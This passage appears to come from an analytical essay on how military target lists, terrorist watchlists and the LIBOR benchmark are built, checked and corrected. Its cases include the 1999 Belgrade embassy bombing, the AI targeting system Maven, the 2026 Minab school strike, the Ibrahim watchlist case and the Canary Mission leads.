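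There is a reasonable case for delegating approval. An official in Washington who reads a short summary may know much less about a place than the commander who proposed the strike. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that she will then usually accept his proposal, so letting him decide may save days and lose little real checking. The case is weaker where officials in Washington know more than the commander, for example about a strike's likely diplomatic consequences. It also assumes that the commander has the time and staff to check.

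Whether approval sits in Washington or in the field, these levels restrict who can approve a strike more tightly than who can enter a target. Any agency may propose a target, whereas the strike may need the defense secretary's agreement. This is a sensible use of senior officials' time only if the facts in the file are right, because those facts partly determine which rank must approve the strike. If the file describes a block of flats as an empty warehouse, the estimate of civilian deaths may be close to zero, and a strike that badly needs a second look may never reach a senior official. Even if senior officials review the strike, they may take the entered facts on trust.

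### The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA ‘Nominated’ Target NATO Mistakenly Hit*, the embassy was several hundred yards from the building NATO said it was aiming for.

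The CIA had nominated the target. In July 1999 its director, George Tenet, told the House intelligence committee that it was the only target the agency had nominated in the campaign, The Independent reported. According to Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*, he explained that the CIA had used outdated maps and plotted only an approximate location for the building.

Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre testified at the same hearing about why nobody had stopped the strike (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He found no fault with the orders from senior leaders. Nobody had the authority to attack an embassy, he said, "and everybody knew it". He also cleared the bomber crew, who had done what they were told.

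The error began when an analyst used an unsuitable method to locate the directorate on a map that the mapping agency had made for another purpose. Several intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington, but the reviewers of this file missed the mistake. The file did not record how the analyst had found the location.

The proposed target then went to senior officers and officials for approval. They asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, how it served the Yugoslav war effort, and how much unintended damage an attack might do. They did not normally question a target's location, because they assumed somebody had already established it. Hamre believed they would have questioned this one if the file had listed the analyst's method. They may have been right about the directorate on every question, but the estimate of unintended damage would have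 been for the wrong building.

The no-strike list should have been another safeguard, but the databases behind it were out of date. A few people in the US government knew where the embassy was, but nobody consulted them while preparing the target. Before the hearing, the New York Times reported that, according to the CIA's inspector general, an analyst had raised concerns that went unheeded.

The procedure made it hard to put the wrong organisation on the target list, but did much less to prevent someone from entering the wrong building. A target entry contains a location as well as a name, and an aircrew bombs the location. Hamre said it was not too easy to put a target on the list, because the directorate was an appropriate target. That answer is too generous because it considers only the choice of organisation.

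He also stressed that, of more than 900 targets struck in the campaign, this was the only one that staff had misidentified while developing it, an error rate of about 0.1%. The real rate may be higher, because investigators had not yet established whether the cause was human or mechanical in 14 of the campaign's 30 known cases of unintended damage. Bombing the wrong warehouse would also have attracted far less attention than bombing an embassy, and might never have been counted.

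Tenet called the bombing an intelligence error. Hamre disagreed and accepted blame on the Defense Department's behalf, because its crew had carried out its order. He saw no evidence that anyone had acted on purpose, though many Chinese officials suspected that someone had. According to Time, the CIA quickly gave up any role in targeting. This removed one inexperienced nominator but did nothing to catch a wrong location entered by someone else.

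Hamre suggested that target files should describe how the analyst found the location, with a higher standard for office buildings in cities than for something as distinctive as an oil refinery. The 2016 procedure partly meets this suggestion. Agencies must now consider a target's location and sources when they vet it, and the procedure ranks the sources analysts should use to establish the location. If an agency shares its analyst's doubts, it can also cast a nonconcurring vote with written reasons. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to a warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". These safeguards work only if the agencies have time to vet the targets that commands send them.

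### Maven and the capacity to check

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI software for finding and attacking targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how people use it. AI models search satellite images, drone video and other data, and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target. Human analysts are responsible for reviewing these labels. A user can then select a target, compare the weapons available nearby, order the strike and watch the result, all in one program. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that people previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

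Each transfer slowed the process, but it also gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake. A single program can keep nominating, checking and approving separate if it gives different users different permissions. Otherwise, one person may be able to do all three.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports figures from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Maven. Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain in speed, but it cites an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, so the two accounts probably have the same origin. According to Tom's Hardware, the head of the NGA said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That rate is higher than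 Manson's, but the two may have been counting different things.

At 20 candidates per session, the agencies would need 50 vetting sessions a day to keep up with 1,000 targets a day, and 250 to keep up with 5,000. Even a ten-minute check of each of 5,000 targets would occupy more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

This comparison exaggerates the problem in some respects. Officers may discard most of what Maven finds before vetting. Much of the rest may be vehicles or launchers that will soon move, so officers must attack them through *dynamic targeting*, a faster procedure for targets that nobody could plan for. The instruction also does not specify how many vetting sessions the agencies can run at once. But if officers want to attack the same share of what Maven finds as before, a fivefold rise in its output means five times as many targets to check.

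The number of targets the US has attacked in its war with Iran does not show how well anyone checked them. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March 2026, less than a week after the strikes began. They hit 1,000 of those in the first 24 hours, so the pace then fell to a few hundred a day. The size of the first day's bombing does not prove that commanders skipped vetting, because the military may have prepared much of the opening list long beforehand. If the agencies ran ten sessions at a time, they could vet 1,000 targets in 50 working days.

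It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, long before Maven existed. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the speed of the campaign need not be due to AI, though she had separate reporting that the military was using Maven in it.

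Supporters of Maven argue that it gives people more time to think. CSIS contends that it can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Maven's founding director, the retired Marine colonel Drew Cukor, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. If software collects the data, an analyst could study each target for longer and still finish sooner.

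Whether this happens depends on how many analysts remain. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If Cukor's 3% applied to the old cell, it did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. The new cell could do only a third as much, even if its 20 members did nothing but analysis. This calculation is rough, because Cukor was not describing that cell and AI may now do some of the analysis well. Still, it suggests that the corps used most of the time saved to run the cell with fewer people.

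Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little information about why the software had chosen them. He is only one soldier, but his experience resembles that of the programmers who approved an AI agent's commands by reflex. Under the 2016 procedure, the analyst who nominates a warehouse has formed her own suspicion about it, whereas a soldier who accepts a suggestion from Maven may have no opinion about the target, so the later checks matter even more.

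### The 2026 doctrine and the military's reply

The Pentagon also approved a new joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Under the new doctrine, AI could start some steps while a human supervises, whereas previously a human operator started each action. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and drew on lessons from past operations.

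Amoussou does not say which steps AI may start. If software may only propose targets for study, the change is fairly modest, because any US agency can already do so and the proposal still has to pass review, vetting and validation. The change would be more serious if software could put targets forward for attack.

The Air Force's own targeting doctrine, released on 1 May 2026, shows part of the revision. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the document incorporates updates to the joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions. It also adds requirements on reducing civilian harm, the subject of the Pentagon programme that the administration ended in 2025.

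The military answers concerns about AI targeting by saying that people remain in charge. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders control every use of force. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper as saying in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSIS's account of Maven is consistent with this, since a user has to order the strike.

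Yet humans also made the final decision in Belgrade, with far fewer targets to consider and no AI speeding up the process. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon could address this concern by publishing how many of the targets struck in Iran had been vetted by intelligence agencies, how long the agencies had for each one, and how often a commander went ahead after an agency voted to nonconcur.

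## Who may correct or remove an entry

A target file that was accurate when intelligence agencies vetted it can be dangerously wrong ten years later because a building once occupied by soldiers is now occupied by children. If few people have permission to correct the file, and those who notice the change cannot reach them, the error may remain until somebody acts on the outdated file.

### Write access to the US target database

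US forces store their targets in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). Under the 2016 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only accounts belonging to *responsible producers* may create, update or delete records in the database's controlled part. These are organisations that the Pentagon has put in charge of a subject, and their experts confirm that the records are finished intelligence. Other organisations may hold a producer code, a lesser permission that lets them build and own records elsewhere in the database. To change a controlled record, they must send the responsible producer a data change request for review. An analyst whose organisation has no producer code apparently cannot send even a request through the database.

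If any analyst could overwrite a record, a commander could not tell whether an expert had checked the current version. The rules are even stricter for the exact points at which forces aim their weapons. Nobody may edit the coordinates of these points. If the coordinates are wrong, staff must delete the point and create a new one with a new identifier, which presumably stops planners from confusing the two.

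The drawback is that the office that knows about an error may not have permission to fix it, and the office that does may be busy. The instruction's guidance on sharing out target work assumes that the programme behind these records may stop or slow down during a crisis, when commanders are most likely to need the records.

The Joint Chiefs therefore also require expiry dates. Every target file has an *intelligence cut-off date*, the date of the latest intelligence behind it, and each command sets a limit on how old that intelligence may be. Once a target passes the limit, staff must notify the officer who validates targets, and the target comes off the list. It should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. The Joint Chiefs do not set a maximum age themselves, so a command can make the rule strict or almost meaningless. If a target is within the limit, the agencies vet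 it again only if someone notices that its function has changed significantly.

Taking a target off a list is much easier than adding one. The validating officer can do it at any time, without a vote by the intelligence agencies. Staff only have to record when and why they removed the target. In the instruction's made-up example, they remove a man eight weeks after his confirmed death. Such a delay could be dangerous if somebody else is using the target's phone, as sometimes happened in Gaza.

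Removals can reasonably require less checking than additions. If an officer wrongly removes an enemy depot from the list, the depot stands for a while longer and the command can list it again, whereas a wrong addition may kill people. But removing an entry from the list does not correct the database behind it. If the database still describes a school as a depot, another planner can nominate the school for the next list.

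### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Satellite images and videos show much of what happened, but most explanations of the mistake come from officials who spoke anonymously.

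The building had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) used satellite images to date later changes to the site. A wall had separated the building from the base since 2015, and the site had separate entrances by early 2016. By 2017, an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth.

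The US target record still described a military site. One person told the Post that the record identified the building as a factory, but according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it was classified as a naval facility. Either label could make the building look like something US forces were allowed to attack.

Each target record has one organisation responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that, for the school, this was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or Central Command's own intelligence staff. If even that person was unsure which, an analyst who spotted the error may not have known whom to tell.

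According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst spotted the changes and noted them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. A US official similarly told the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026) that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike but that the people developing targets did not know. None of these accounts mentions whether the analyst sent a change request or had permission to send one.

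The old software made such failures more likely. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases were never connected to it. An automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Staff had another chance to correct the record as the war approached, but they had little time. Planners added hundreds of locations to the target list in the final weeks. The school may already have been on a list by then, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if it wasn't. Three people familiar with vetting said older targets like this one may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

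Alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software also repeatedly prompted users to recheck outdated intelligence, three sources told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency", according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. If the sources are right, the software detected that the intelligence was old but did not stop commanders from using it. The sources do not give Central Command's age limit for intelligence, so their accounts do not establish that anyone broke the expiry rule.

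It is also unclear whether the intelligence agencies vetted the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Even if the agencies did vet the school, they may have relied on the same old record.

Somebody could also have entered the correct information in the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date. His office had been updating it, but the work stopped because Hegseth shrank the office.

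The first bombs of the war fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab began phoning parents to come and collect their children. Some families were still on their way when the school collapsed, at around 10:45 according to the provincial governor. Airwars, a London group that investigates deaths in conflicts, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13. It puts the total between 157 and 168. The local prosecutor's final count is 156, while Iranian state media have reported higher figures.

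### What officials have said publicly

US officials have publicly confirmed very little of this. In March President Donald Trump blamed Iran. In late June he said "I don't think it was us", and in July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike. Hegseth said that the Pentagon was investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. Admiral Cooper of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but did not accept responsibility.

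A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and, according to members of Congress, submitted an initial report in April. Central Command then kept it for further review. An official told Cohen that the review took time because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article hostile to the administration, says Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

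In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

The secrecy may also have prevented other corrections. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what service members had told investigators, although these accounts could have helped commanders who were still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the DIA's usual detailed review of the intelligence. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. But even a perfect investigation of one school does little to correct outdated records on other buildings if the people responsible for those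 records cannot read it.

### How far AI was to blame

Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven software to identify top-priority targets in the campaign (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to the Post, Maven suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance while the military was planning the war. Nobody has established publicly what Maven did with the school's record.

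In the weeks after the strike, most insiders blamed people. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the site was probably on a list analysts had compiled over decades, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the strike with a 2015 US attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians.

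Later reports described a larger role for AI. According to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), officials familiar with the Pentagon's findings told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had identified compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, as well as the outdated record. Bloomberg's October report described the finding as an overreliance on AI.

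These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. People built the wall in 2015 and left the 2019 note in the wrong tool, and people working without AI could have bombed the school from the same record. But software that ranks targets and supplies coordinates can make an old record look ready to use, and it leaves people less time to question the record. The later accounts probably deserve more weight because their sources knew the investigation's findings, although "overreliance" could mean anything from trusting a ranking to employing too few analysts. Albergotti's argument is about what AI could have done. Maven was already in use on 28 February, but nobody has reported that it identified the school.

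Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first work on Maven, blamed the command, telling the Los Angeles Times that it had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could already barely find people to do it.

The military and Palantir, the company behind Maven, have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command also now uses more public information, and its staff review planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike.

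Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases or, according to Pentagon officials, remove targets on its own. This limit is probably sensible, because software with write access could spread its own mistakes through thousands of records. But it means that Maven, much like the analyst in 2019, can flag an error but not fix it. The new checks will help only if the military also has enough people with write access and requires them to resolve each flag before a strike.

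### One form and nine years

The record in Minab was presumably accurate when first entered. Other entries are wrong from the start, and *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* showed how long one can take to correct. In November 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form to put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on several government watchlists. He was supposed to mark the lists on which she should *not* appear, but he did the opposite and so nominated her for the no-fly list by mistake.

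In January 2005, police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Ibrahim and held her for about two hours. The government let her fly to Malaysia the next day but then revoked her student visa, and she could not return to Stanford. She asked the Transportation Security Administration to correct her records. About a year later, it replied by letter without telling her whether she was or had been on a list.

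Ibrahim sued in January 2006. The government argued that she had no right to bring parts of the case and that much of the evidence was secret. An appeals court revived her claims twice. The FBI agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him under oath in September 2013. By the trial that December, the government had conceded that she was not a threat to national security.

Judge William Alsup ruled in her favour in January 2014, nine years after her arrest. He ordered the government to trace the mistake through its databases and correct it everywhere. Removing her from the no-fly list had not been enough, because agencies copy information from one another. Alsup compared a wrong entry to "a bad credit report that will never go away". The agent had meant to put her on some other lists, though, so his mistake does not explain everything that happened to her.

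In both cases, the person who knew about the error could not correct it. The analyst's note about the school never reached anyone who would change the record. Ibrahim knew that she was not a terrorist, but she could not see the entry or the form. The FBI agent could have recognised his mistake immediately, but nobody showed him the form and asked him about it for almost nine years.

### The costs of adding and removing

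The mistaken nomination took one agent a few minutes. To correct it, Ibrahim needed eight years of litigation and lawyers who later sought more than $3 million in fees. Most people on a watchlist could not afford that, and many never learn why an airline turned them away. This case is extreme, since agencies presumably correct many errors without a lawsuit. But it shows how an organisation can let its own staff add entries easily while making it very slow and expensive for anyone else to correct them.

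The time an error survives matters as much as how often errors occur. If conditions stay roughly constant, then

wrong entries on the list = new errors per year × average years before correction

Suppose an agency enters 100 wrong records a year, and another 300 records become wrong each year because people move or buildings change use. If an error lasts five years on average, the list will contain about 400 × 5 = 2,000 wrong records. Perfect vetting of new entries would prevent the 100 wrong entries a year and reduce the total to 1,500. Correcting errors within six months on average would reduce it to 200, even with no improvement in vetting. Careful vetting could not have prevented the error in Minab, because the building became a school after it was entered.

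Officials may still prefer to leave a doubtful entry alone. If an official removes a name from a watchlist and the person named later blows up a plane, investigators will want to know who removed it. Wrongly leaving a name on the list harms a stranger who may not know whom to blame. An official can therefore protect his career by doing nothing, even when he thinks the entry is probably wrong.

### When a correction is false

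Making entries easy to correct or remove is risky too. Without adding an entry, a corrupt insider or a hacker could help an attacker board a plane by deleting a name from a watchlist, or might protect soldiers by relabeling their barracks as a school. Under the 2016 targeting rules, an officer with authority to validate targets could also remove a genuine one by mistake, without a vote by any intelligence agency.

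An enemy might be able to mislead analysts without access to the database. If analysts treat a playground as proof that a building is a school, an army can paint one outside its headquarters. Hegseth claimed in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools. His office gave the Post no further evidence, but armed groups and governments do sometimes hide behind civilians. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction, a school or hospital can lose its protection if forces use it for military purposes.

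Whether to remove a doubtful target depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the entry is wrong, *H* the harm of attacking a wrong target and *T* the cost of sparing a real one. Removing the entry does less expected harm than keeping it when pH is greater than (1 − p)T, which means when

p > T / (H + T)

If bombing a school is 20 times as bad as sparing a real depot, commanders should remove the target once the chance of error exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A temporary hold requires less evidence. If a delay is only a tenth as bad as sparing the depot altogether, and a check during the delay would settle the question, even a 0.5% chance of error justifies the hold. An analyst's note that the building is now a school would put the chance of error well above 0.5%.

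This suggests letting many people suspend a target but only a few delete it or change its record. The arrangement would fail if nobody had to resolve the doubts, because a hold could last forever. An opponent who found a way to raise doubts could also suspend hundreds of targets at once. A watchlist agency would have to be more careful about suspending entries, since a dangerous passenger might fly during the delay. It could replace a flight ban with a thorough search while it checked the entry.

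How likely a reported error is to be real also depends on who reports it. The Decoder notes that some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a human reviewer. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab. But members of the public can suggest changes to online maps, and somebody who wants to protect a weapons depot has a strong reason to suggest a false one.

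## Inputs supplied by outsiders

Organisations often act on information from outsiders whom they cannot discipline and whose methods they cannot see. An airport officer who pulls aside a traveller on a watchlist probably does not know which agency added the name. A bank that turns down a borrower over a low credit score usually does not know how the credit agency calculated it. The supplier may say that it only passed on information and somebody else decided what to do with it. If each side holds the other responsible, the information may go unchecked.

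### Nominations to the US terrorist watchlist

The US terrorist watchlist combines names from many agencies and is shared with many others. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office, describes the procedure. Intelligence and federal law enforcement agencies may nominate people, including US citizens. Nominations concerning international terrorism go first to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a larger, classified database. Only the FBI may make nominations concerning purely domestic terrorism. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI administers, makes the final decision on both kinds. Airport screeners, border officers, visa officials and local police then act on the list.

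In 2013, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI nominated the most people to the classified American database of suspected terrorists, according to secret documents described in The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014). Some information came from people who did not know they were supplying it. A CIA programme called Hydra secretly took data from foreign governments, and in a trial the agency compared the names of 555 Pakistanis in the database with Pakistani passport records. A Pakistani passport clerk's mistake could therefore have entered the database.

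The usual standard of evidence is reasonable suspicion that the person is, has been or intends to be engaged in terrorism. Under the government's guidelines, which The Intercept published, officials did not need "concrete facts" to meet it. To put someone on the no-fly list, officials must also judge that the person threatens to attack an aircraft, the United States or a US government facility abroad, or is able and likely to commit some other violent act of terrorism. A separate category covers people who do not meet the basic standard but are connected to a suspect. Citizens in that category can still fly but may lose access to faster airport screening. This is sensible because weaker evidence leads to milder consequences.

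In 2014, during a lawsuit by a man who believed he was on the no-fly list, government lawyers disclosed how many nominations the screening center had rejected. Their answers appear in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Joint Appendix* (2016), a collection of court papers from a later case.

| Fiscal year | Nominations | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 227,932 | 508 | 0.2% |
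| 2010 | 250,847 | 1,628 | 0.6% |
| 2011 | 274,470 | 2,776 | 1.0% |
| 2012 | 336,712 | 4,356 | 1.3% |
| 2013 | 468,749 | 4,915 | 1.0% |

The 99% acceptance rate for 2013 is a share of nominations, not of people. PBS reported that, as an official later explained, a "nomination" could also be a change or update to an existing name. According to the leaked documents, the classified database received more than 240 new nominations a day, or about 88,000 a year. If the watchlist received a similar number of new people and every rejection in 2013 concerned one of them, the screening center rejected about 6% of new people. This estimate is rough because the two databases differ and the counterterrorism center may reject some nominations before the screening center sees them.

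Even an exact figure would reveal little about how carefully the center checks evidence. Its staff only have to record that a rejected nomination lacked the "minimum criteria", which cover both identifying details and evidence of terrorism, so some of the 4,915 rejections may have been for a missing date of birth. The government also said that it does not normally keep track of people it has listed by mistake, so the center cannot calculate how many wrong nominations it accepts. That number matters more than the share of all nominations it accepts.

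Complaints give some idea of how many watchlist entries fail review. Between December 2021 and September 2023, US citizens and permanent residents sent the government about 20,000 complaints about travel screening. GAO found that 289 of these concerned the watchlist. In 21 cases, officials had confused the traveller with somebody on the list. The other 268 people were on it, and the government removed 88 of them, about a third, and moved nine to a less restrictive category.

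The error rate for the whole list could be much lower, since people with a strong case are presumably more likely to complain. Some of the 88 may have belonged on the list when an agency nominated them. But 33% of reviews led to removal, while only a few per cent of nominations were rejected at entry, which suggests that reviewers catch many mistakes that the initial check misses. Most people on the list never get a review, because the government generally refuses to confirm or deny that someone is listed.

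That secrecy also protects the nominator. In Rahinah Ibrahim's 2014 case, the plaintiff asked for the name, agency and title of everyone involved in the nomination, and the government declined to answer. An agency that nominates carelessly therefore runs little risk that the person it harmed will find out.

### Names from an anonymous website

Agencies must at least meet a written standard to nominate people to the watchlist. In 2025, US immigration officials took most of their leads on student protesters from Canary Mission, an anonymously run private website. The site says it documents people who promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews, and it mostly profiles pro-Palestinian activists.

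The details emerged that July at the trial of *AAUP v. Rubio*, in which associations of academics challenged the arrest and attempted deportation of foreign students and scholars. Peter Hatch, a senior intelligence official at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), testified that in March he received a list of more than 5,000 names to investigate. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, according to The Hill's *Student protesters selected for investigation drawn from pro-Israel website*. The government moved analysts from counterterrorism, trade and cybercrime units into a "Tiger Team" to get through the list, according to Courthouse News' *Terrorism units reassigned to target student protesters* (2025).

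The team wrote between 100 and 200 reports. According to First Amendment Watch's summary, Hatch said the reports covered people who had potentially violated US law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AAUP v. Rubio Daily Trial Updates*, written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, states that Hatch's office passed some of the reports to another ICE official, Andre Watson, who referred people to the State Department so that it could revoke their visas or declare them deportable. One report concerned Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University whom agents arrested in March 2025. According to The Tufts Daily's *ICE official confirms use of Canary Mission in Rümeysa Öztürk's arrest* (2025), it included her Canary Mission profile and an opinion article she had co-written for the student newspaper.

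At most 4% of the names led to a report. The rate for foreigners must have been higher, because many of the people on the list were presumably US citizens, whom the government cannot deport. But this pass-through rate is a poor guide to the website's influence. Hatch testified that more than 75% of the deportation referrals his unit prepared were based on Canary Mission, according to JTA's *Deportation filing confirms that Trump officials used Canary Mission list* (2025). An analyst was probably much less likely to investigate a student who had said the same things as Öztürk but had no profile on the site. An organisation should therefore measure a supplier's influence by the share of its own actions that began with that supplier, as well as by the share of the supplier's names it acted on.

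The government denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions. Hatch said that his team did not regard Canary Mission as an authoritative source and checked the information for itself. Those checks address the concern that the website might have invented facts, but not the concern about whom it selected. Analysts who check 5,000 names from one side of a political dispute will write reports about people on that side, however accurate each report is.

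In September 2025, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreigners for their pro-Palestinian speech. His 161-page opinion found that the government "viewed" the site "as a primary source", according to Working Immigrants' *DHS used private sources to identify foreign students* (2025). In January 2026, he ordered protection against retaliation for members of the associations that had sued, but not for all foreign students and scholars. Hatch had defended what the US military would call the vetting of targets, but the ruling concerned their validation. Öztürk had co-written the article, but it was still unlawful to target her for it.

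The ruling holds officials responsible for what they did with the names. It does little about the supplier, which had no contract with the government and had not promised accuracy. Nobody gave the website's operators permission to start federal investigations, but they came close to having it because officials chose to work through their list.

### How one bank could move LIBOR

Hatch's analysts could check a profile against public records, but the bank estimates behind LIBOR were much harder to check because they were opinions. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was for decades the benchmark for interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. The calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. Payments on existing contracts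 then changed automatically, without anyone deciding whether to accept the result.

Discarding extreme figures limits how far one dishonest bank can move the rate, but the bank can still move it. Suppose eight banks honestly submit 2.00, 2.02, 2.04, 2.06, 2.08, 2.10, 2.12 and 2.14%. The calculation drops two figures at each end and averages the middle four, which gives 2.07%. The bank at 2.10% would profit from a lower rate, so it submits 1.50% instead. The table shows the resulting rate, and the rate if the bank's neighbours join in.

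| Banks that submit 1.50% | Figures averaged | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04, 2.06, 2.08, 2.10 | 2.07% |
| The bank at 2.10 | 2.02, 2.04, 2.06, 2.08 | 2.05% |
| The banks at 2.10 and 2.08 | 2.00, 2.02, 2.04, 2.06 | 2.03% |
| The banks at 2.10, 2.08 and 2.06 | 1.50, 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 | 1.89% |

The benchmark falls by 0.02 percentage points even though the calculation discards the single bank's false figure. With that figure at the bottom, another bank's honest 2.02% replaces the first bank's honest 2.10% in the average, which lowers it by (2.10 − 2.02) / 4 = 0.02. On $10 billion of three-month contracts, that is worth about $500,000. A more plausible lie of 2.01% would have had the same effect and attracted less suspicion. The bank at 2.00% could submit 1.50% without changing the benchmark, because the calculation was already discarding its figure.

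Under the formula, one bank also has more influence when the others disagree. If the honest figures were ten times as far apart, as they might be in a financial crisis, the same manoeuvre would move the rate by 0.2 points. The protection largely fails once three banks collude, because the calculation discards only the two lowest figures and the third false one enters the average.

In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay American and British authorities about $450 million over its LIBOR submissions. Its derivatives traders had asked the employees who submitted the figures to raise or lower them, and during the financial crisis the bank had also submitted low figures to avoid looking weak. Holding individuals responsible was harder. Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, went to prison in 2015 for rigging LIBOR, but the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025. The trial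 judge had told the jury that a submission influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be a genuine estimate. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided whether Hayes's submissions were genuine. Clear written rules about what a submitter may consider would have made that question easier to answer.

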